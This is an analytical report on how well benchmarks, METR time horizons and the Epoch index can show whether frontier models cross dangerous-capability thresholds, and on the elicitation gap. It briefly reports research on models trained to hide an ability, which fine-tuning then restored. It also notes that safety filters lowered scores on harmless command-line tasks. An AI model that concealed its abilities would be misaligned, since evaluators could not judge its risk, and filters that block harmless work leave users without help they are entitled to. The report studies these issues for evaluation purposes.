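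This is a serious limitation when a capability threshold is above the level of existing models. The company needs items at the threshold, but its models have not yet solved most of them. The models' results can show that an item is too hard for them, but not whether it is just above the threshold or far above it. Only human results or expert judgement can be used to estimate its difficulty in advance.

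An item may also be unsolved because it is broken. If the answer key is wrong, capable models fail the item, and a two-parameter model can fit those failures only by assigning the item a high difficulty or a low discrimination. If all 20 items of difficulty 4 in the worked example had wrong keys, the formula would still give an error of 0.39 at ability 4, but the real error would be 0.84, larger than before the tester replaced any items.

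Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, developed a way to find such items. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and some that ask which of several responses is best. They then fitted a four-parameter model:

P = c + (d - c) / (1 + e^-a(θ - b))

The new parameter, d, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer in the key. For a sound item, however hard, d should be close to 1. For an item with a wrong key, it may be close to 0, because stronger models are less likely to give the keyed answer. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better.

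The researchers flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they could fit. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. These percentages come mainly from GPT-5.4, which weighed other models' arguments for and against each answer key, so mistakes that strong models share could inflate them. The researchers also checked by hand the items with the strongest signals. In one, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in total over 30 days. The keyed answer is 150, an error copied from an older benchmark, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

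Land and Bikel separately examined 27 items on which every model had disagreed with the key, apart from six specialised models that score responses. They found that 22 were mislabelled and five were subjective, so none was simply hard. This finding doesn't carry over directly to tests such as FrontierMath. All but two of the 27 items offered only two options, and a model that found such an item too difficult would still be right about half the time. More than a hundred wrong answers to the same item therefore point to a bad key. Guessing rarely works on an open-ended problem, so difficulty alone can explain why every model fails it.

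The method can also flag difficult items that are keyed correctly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it flagged six items whose keys the researchers assumed to be correct. Weaker models seemed to answer these almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, so an expert has to decide which it is. The method also needs results from many models. Of the 100 items it ranked as most suspicious, 98% were mislabelled when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29 and 71% when it used seven. A company that keeps a weapons-related test private may have results from only a handful of models, so it would depend more on expert review.

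### Assumptions that language models strain

A standard item response model assumes that a single ability explains the results, which arguably suits language models better than people. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that because all language models first learn to predict internet text, this shared training may dominate their performance everywhere. Results from Humanity's Last Exam partly support this. Sharma and colleagues found that the exam's subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, close to the 3.1% for simulated models with only one ability. The same check would usually have detected distinct subject abilities, even if they had a correlation of 0.8. However, the models' rankings varied more from subject to subject than a single ability would predict.

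On the safety benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%. These benchmarks measure behaviour more than capability, and a model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too, so a single scale was unlikely to fit. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that a high average correlation between items can hide several distinct abilities. This is a risk for threshold decisions because a model could be unusually good at one dangerous skill and still get an unremarkable overall estimate.

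The standard error also assumes that items are independent once ability is accounted for. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this assumption can fail even when a model answers each item without memory of the others, as language models usually do. Two items may both depend on some skill or fact beyond the measured ability, so that success on one still predicts success on the other. Near-copies are the clearest case, and four of the 27 items that Land and Bikel inspected were versions of one question about a fraction. If a test of 100 items consisted of 25 questions in four versions each, and models always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the test would carry the information of 25 items and its true standard error would be twice the reported one.

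Language models most visibly violate the assumption of a common order. In the Rasch model, the items have the same order of difficulty for every test taker. The two-parameter model is a little looser, but a language model with higher ability must still have a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds, using results from 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It extended the Rasch model by giving every language model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map. The further a language model is from an item, the lower its chance of solving it, so two equally able models can find different items easy.

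Two of the models, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, solved nearly the same number of items (3,253 and 3,239) but did well on different tasks. The Phi model scored 92% on questions about the order of adjectives and 22% on geometric shapes, while the Llama model scored 56% on both. Each task has 250 questions, so luck cannot explain such large gaps in opposite directions. Exactly one of the two models was right on 2,158 items (37%), but this count proves little, because two models with the same 56% chance on every item would disagree on about 49% of them by luck.

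Much of the pattern came from the form of the answers. In one task, Web of Lies, the correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. One model got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and another did the reverse. When Luo and colleagues estimated how much the form of the answers raised or lowered each model's score and removed that effect, the Phi model fell from 396th place to 814th and the Llama model rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

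The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 models by scoring the same questions in two ways, by the letter of the chosen option and by its text. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.88 after a similar adjustment to the letter-based scores. The extreme cases also do not show how the strongest models behave. A third model in the Web of Lies comparison, which solved 73% of all items, did well on both kinds of answer.

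Differences between models in the order of item difficulty matter most when a new model differs in kind from the models used for calibration. If a new training method makes one type of item much easier, the model's estimated ability will depend on how many items of that type the test contains. Items with difficulty near the threshold may also no longer be near it for that model. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the new model's results on each type of item with the results expected from its estimated overall ability.

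## Scales built from human task time and from many benchmarks combined

Two well-known scales of AI ability have no maximum score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given probability, usually one half. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a composite index of ability that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Both can keep rising as models improve, but only if someone supplies tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. A company that sets a cut score on either scale therefore still has to watch for a ceiling.

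### How METR measures a time horizon

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that a task typically got about four attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because it had no usable times for them.

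The professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knows the code could finish it much faster.

Each model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, P, on a task that takes people time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

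This closely resembles the two-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of item difficulty. When the human time t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each AI model. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

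For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of 0.6. This curve is very shallow and predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over tasks of similar length, and individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

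### A ceiling without a maximum score

None of METR's tasks takes people more than 30 hours. The formula can return a longer horizon, but that result depends entirely on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape beyond 30 hours. If a model solved every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

METR's uncertainty was already large before any model got that far. The table gives its estimates for three Anthropic models. The last column converts the width of each interval into months of progress, using the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

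| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Months of progress within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 10 |

In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The error had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or seven months of progress at the current pace.

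METR expanded its task set that January in anticipation of this problem. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new horizons generally fell within the intervals from its earlier estimates. By May it was testing Mythos Preview, and only five of the 228 tasks were as long as that model's estimated horizon. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Mythos Preview's interval is proportionally narrower than Opus 4.6's, but that doesn't make the estimate more reliable. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, which shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. This method assumes that the human times and the shape of the curve are correct, even though Mythos Preview's upper bound of 55 hours is almost twice as long as the longest task.

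The shallow curve explains why the intervals are so wide. A model with twice the horizon of Opus 4.6 and the same slope would solve about 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 tasks in the set that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. If a model either always or never solves a given task, sampling only 19 tasks gives its success rate a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 10-point gain from doubling the horizon. Comparing two models on the same tasks removes some of this error, and shorter tasks help a little, but the strongest models already solve most of those.

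The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so a company that had set a cut score at 24 hours could not have ruled out that the model was above it, even though the estimate was only half the cut score. Readers can at least see from such a wide interval that they should not rely on the estimate.

### How the analysis changes the estimate

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry repeated the analysis under other reasonable assumptions. The assumptions mattered most for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on the few long tasks.

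| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
| Correction for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row credits Opus 4.6 with better results than it really had, yet its horizon gets shorter. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A model could therefore become more reliable on easy tasks and appear less capable overall.

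The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 consistently solved one task that Opus 4.5 had never solved. The influence of a handful of long tasks on the estimate is very large, and this is a more likely explanation than leaked solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation problems.

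The correction for noise is the least certain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR's figures for the longest tasks are probably too high. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to noise-free data. The true reduction in the strongest models' horizons could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

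Other corrections go the opposite way. METR ignores people's failed attempts when estimating how long tasks take, although a failure after many hours suggests that a task is long. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the task times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one professional's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

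The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test and that might still affect the doubling time. Kwa makes a similar distinction and considers the long-run trend more important than any single model's horizon. Threshold decisions, however, compare a model's horizon with a cut score, and METR measures individual horizons less well than the trend.

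### Whether every doubling means the same

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve constrained only so that difficulty could not fall as human time rose. They then used each version to predict results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and the spline versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

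The fitted curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes people half an hour is barely harder for AI than one that takes them two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat stretch exaggerates progress because a small gain in ability there produces a large increase in the time horizon. On a steep stretch, a large gain in ability would produce only a small increase. That would be score compression on a scale with no maximum, and METR's standard curve could not show it.

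The reanalysis changes little for today's strongest models, since their horizons are far above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability on these tasks well, but its labels in minutes and hours are less trustworthy.

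It is unclear how time horizons behave beyond a day of human work. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that long projects usually break down into shorter pieces, and that few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is an hour-long task. If so, difficulty may rise slowly with length, and modest gains in ability could lengthen horizons sharply. Cotra doubts that long projects can be fully broken down this way, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. A colleague has suggested that the calendar time a large team would need is a better measure of difficulty.

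Outside METR's software tasks, human time is often a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.42 between fitted difficulty and human time on 1,676 tasks. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although price should roughly reflect hours of work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, warns against reading the resulting horizons as constants of a model, because they summarize one benchmark. A company could not infer anything from a 16-hour software horizon about a model's ability to do a day's work in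 a biology laboratory.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage of long tasks by building new ones. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on harder tasks with checkable answers and found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Two months later, Cotra raised it to over 100 hours on tasks like those in the old set, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on them. The January forecast looks closer to the 27-hour result, but the tasks have changed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

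The update also included tasks that require judgement and that software cannot easily grade. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

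For thresholds on AI research, a long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is weak evidence that a model could replace a researcher. Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to study and whether a result means anything. Developers have improved their models' coding and mathematics largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and such judgement is harder to train that way.

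Scores on the evaluation-design task bunched at the bottom, as they did on the unsolved Erdős problems. The result is evidence that public models could not yet do this work to METR's standard, but it doesn't show how close they were. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times altogether. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single item:

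score = 1 / (1 + e^-α(C - D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak from strong models. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of published results.

Benchmarks can be put on a common scale if some models have been tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model and a middling one were tested on an easy exam, and the middling model and a new one were tested on a hard exam. The old and new models share no test, but they can be placed on the same scale because both can be compared with the middling one. A saturated benchmark is still useful on this scale because it separates older models, while harder benchmarks separate the strongest ones. The method's weakness is that these overlaps are scarce. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the main constraint on the analysis was how few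 benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since no score on the index corresponds to a task a person could recognise. A point is easiest to interpret as time. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate one point represents roughly 26 days of progress.

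A model's score on the index can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gives it 169, presumably because new results had altered the fit. Three points correspond to more than two months of progress, so if a company set a cut score on the index, an old model could cross it without having changed.

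A combined scale has a ceiling again once its hardest benchmarks saturate, because one percentage point at a score of 98% changes the capability estimate about 13 times as much as one near 50%. If α were 1, GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4 would put it about 3.7 units above that test's difficulty, and a perfect score would set no upper limit on the estimate.

Broken grading, by contrast, holds the estimate down. If flawed tasks limit scores on SWE-bench Verified to 84%, even a perfect programmer would appear only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Other benchmarks in the index can correct this only if they are still hard enough for the newest models. Once few of them are, the estimate for a frontier model depends on a small number of tests, even though the full index draws on dozens.

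Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. The choice of models affects the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. With the latest internal models included, METR calculated that progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before, up from an earlier estimate of 1.7. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR remained uncertain about the cause. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

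OpenAI has published a more direct measure, the share of its researchers' actual tasks that its agents complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this measure with time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from the Epoch index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

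Some of that gap is probably real, since METR has found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people grade the work as a whole. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If a fifth of the requests that researchers hand over are impossible as stated, no model can reliably exceed 80%. The comparison also depends on converting index points into hours, which adds the errors of one scale to those of the other.

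### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI has tested its index against its own staff's work. The Epoch Automation Reports consist of tasks the organisation does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%. The two models were also close on the index, with 164 and 166 points.

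A month later, both companies had released successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models compared met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

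Compression at the top of the index is probably not the main reason for this tie, though it could produce one like it. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which is about four months of progress at the usual pace. If ceilings had been limiting the index, a gain that large would have been unlikely to show up.

The two models more likely have different strengths, which a single number averages out. Lee's separate indices for mathematics and software show this for the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. Other test makers weight the abilities differently and get a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 commercially important fields and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it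 did badly at software engineering.

Chance and grading may also account for part of the 17 points, since a small organisation's work supplies few tasks and its staff have their own preferences. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to clear a new model just because its index value matches that of a model already judged safe. Two models with the same overall value could differ in virology knowledge as much as these two did in office work.

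### Whether the scales only rank models

Critics of such scales argue that benchmark results can rank models but cannot measure the distances between them. Suppose three models have index values of 150, 160 and 170. A statistician could stretch the top of the scale to make the values 150, 160 and 190, then bend the curves that link capability to scores so that every prediction stayed the same. Both scales would fit the results equally well. The steps on the first scale are equal because of the choice of a logistic curve, and the scores alone cannot show that this choice is right.

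Time horizons involve a similar choice of scale, even though hours are a real unit. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, but measured in hours, each 3.6-month period adds twice as much as the one before. A statement such as "AI progress has doubled its pace", on which one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research depends, can therefore be true on one scale and false on another.

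Defenders can reply that a regular trend is a reason to trust a scale. Time horizons have risen along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale for years, so a bend in that line is a departure from the past, whatever the units mean. Scales can also be checked against each other. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability, including its own index, and found that progress on several of them sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Unrelated scales would be unlikely to all stretch at the same time.

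The reply is reasonable for past models but weaker for the newest ones. Years of regular behaviour don't show how the scale behaves in a range no model had reached before, and a frontier model's value falls in that range. The measures that agreed in Epoch AI's analysis also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in skills whose answers are harder to check.

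How much the objection matters depends on the decision. If a new model is clearly weaker than one a company has already found to lack a dangerous capability, a ranking may be enough to clear it, provided the scale covers the relevant skill. A model that sets a new record is stronger than every model the company has cleared, so the company needs to know how far it is from the threshold. Neither hours nor index points can show this until someone uses another kind of test to establish where on the scale the dangerous capability begins.

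## The elicitation gap: measured performance and obtainable performance

A score on any scale depends partly on how hard the testers worked to get it. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers recorded and the performance they could have obtained. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a claim about what a model can do describes only a testing setup unless researchers also report the elicitation.

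Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, and repeating the same weak test doesn't correct this. Sampling error, by contrast, scatters scores on both sides of the model's long-run average and shrinks as testers add tasks or attempts. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a test's tasks with good tools but only 40% without them. A tester who runs the test a thousand times without the tools gets a precise estimate of 40%, with a confidence interval far below 60%. This is a serious problem for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, because the bias always favours the conclusion that the model lacks the capability.

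The size of the gap depends on the money, time and skill available for elicitation. A national intelligence agency would get different performance from the same model than a student with $20 would, so "obtainable" means little until someone specifies those resources.

### Prompts, users and further training

A finished model can improve a great deal without new large-scale training. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements in 2023, including better prompts and access to a web browser. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. In 2024, as *Frontier Lag* recounts, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research observed that models that fail a task when given only the question often succeed with tools and a better setup.

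When people use a model during a test, their skill affects how much of its capability the test elicits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes sessions in which experts rated the model's help with weapons scenarios from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. They may have applied different standards, but other participants, Anthropic's science fellows, said they had to draw on their own expertise to frame questions that brought out useful answers.

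Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can reveal ability that ordinary prompts miss. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes earlier experiments on models that researchers had trained to hide an ability. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored it. Because the researchers had created the concealment themselves, the result shows that fine-tuning can uncover hidden ability, but not how much hidden ability ordinary models have.

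Some developers have promised to include fine-tuning in their tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of fine-tuning a model on the ability under test and matching the effort to the resources of the people the company worries about. The reviewers gave the company 75% for this part of its policy and asked for details such as how much computing power it would use. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) states, in a heading about tests of sabotage ability, that the company lacks high confidence in its elicitation.

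### Refusals

On a test of dangerous ability, a refusal usually counts as a failure. A model that knows how to do something harmful but declines can therefore get the same score as one that doesn't know how. This matters because someone who steals the model or bypasses its safeguards may not encounter refusals.

Refusals can lower a model's scores, so developers test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used one for its expert sessions, its trials with human users and its automated tests on known biological weapons. Even this version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, which Anthropic judged too few to change its conclusions. It also came from an earlier stage of training than the released model, so it may have been slightly less capable.

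The helpful-only version is sometimes the only one that provides any evidence of ability. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on running political influence campaigns, the finished model refused. The helpful-only version attempted the tasks but fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign on its own.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter filters that can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, the filters against cyberattacks lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic should use Mythos's score to judge what the underlying model can do, and Fable's to judge what an ordinary customer gets.

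### Attempts, tokens and time

If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^n. With a 5% chance per attempt, it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. But attempts at the same task are far from independent, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. If a 5% score means that a model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 50 attempts would still leave it at 5%. Evaluators therefore need an experiment to find out how much repeated attempts raise a model's score.

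The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done the most extensive recent work on the elicitation gap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and in half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

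Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores on every benchmark, from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3-point gain may overstate what a user could obtain, because a task counted as solved if any answer was right, and a user wouldn't know which one to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

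McFadyen and colleagues also raised the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The gains in the table are averages over the six models, relative to the largest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Expanded budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
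| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the spread in the gains was nearly as large as the average gain. HealthBench shows that a small budget is sometimes enough. On Terminal-Bench, the extra tokens added little, partly because the usual budget was already large. But all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit, so their scores are minimums.

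Success rates on hacking tasks rise substantially with larger token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to change a judgement about a threshold. Individual runs at 50 million tokens were inexpensive, averaging about $10 and never exceeding $60, although a full evaluation needs many runs.

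Token budgets also affect time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task that the leading models complete 80% of the time. It was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. In February, AISI had estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months, but here it came from raising the token budget alone.

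Longer tasks need more tokens, which helps to explain the size of this effect. AISI found, in both its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, that the tokens an AI agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

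A larger budget doesn't always help. AISI noted that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software engineering tasks, and results on SWE-bench Pro fit that pattern. A model may also fail to use the budget it has. On CoBench, a test built from past problems in Anthropic's research, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower partly because its investigations were shorter.

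Testers also have limited time. METR had 10 business days of access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran a few tests and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks. With so little time, a tester can hardly try many setups on each task.

### How caps and ceilings hide differences

A token limit can make models of very different ability score the same. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 60 need fewer than 2 million tokens and 40 need between 10 and 50 million. An older and a newer model both solve all 60 short tasks. With enough tokens, the older model would also solve 5 of the long tasks, and the newer one 30.

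| Token limit | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 50 million | 65% | 90% | 25 points |

With the lower limit, the newer model looks no more dangerous than the older one, which the company may already have cleared. The elicitation gap is 5 points for the older model and 30 for the newer one. A company that measured the gap on the older model and assumed it would stay the same would still underestimate the newer model's obtainable score by 25 points.

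AISI's measurements show a milder version of this. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes, against 2 hours for the leading models. With 50 million, the horizons were 4 and 14 hours. The difference grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, but the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. Across all the leading models of the past year, the larger budget made the trend about 60% steeper, which would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. A company whose threshold depends on the pace of progress could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether it has been crossed by changing the token limit.

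Near a test's maximum, even a large improvement in elicitation can raise the score only slightly. In the earlier example of 100 equally hard items, suppose that better tools help a model as much as one extra unit of ability. They would raise a score of 50% to about 73%, but a score of 98.2% to only 99.3%. If the model near the maximum were run once with each setup, it would score no higher with the better tools about 35% of the time. If a model already has a perfect score, the test cannot show any elicitation gap, though the gap could be just as large as at lower scores.

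Evaluators often check elicitation by raising the budget until the score stops rising, which they take to mean that the model has reached its limit. But the score may also stop rising because the model has run out of solvable tasks. This may explain the flat result on SWE-bench Pro, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. A levelled-off score is much better evidence of a model's limit if stronger models score higher on the same test.

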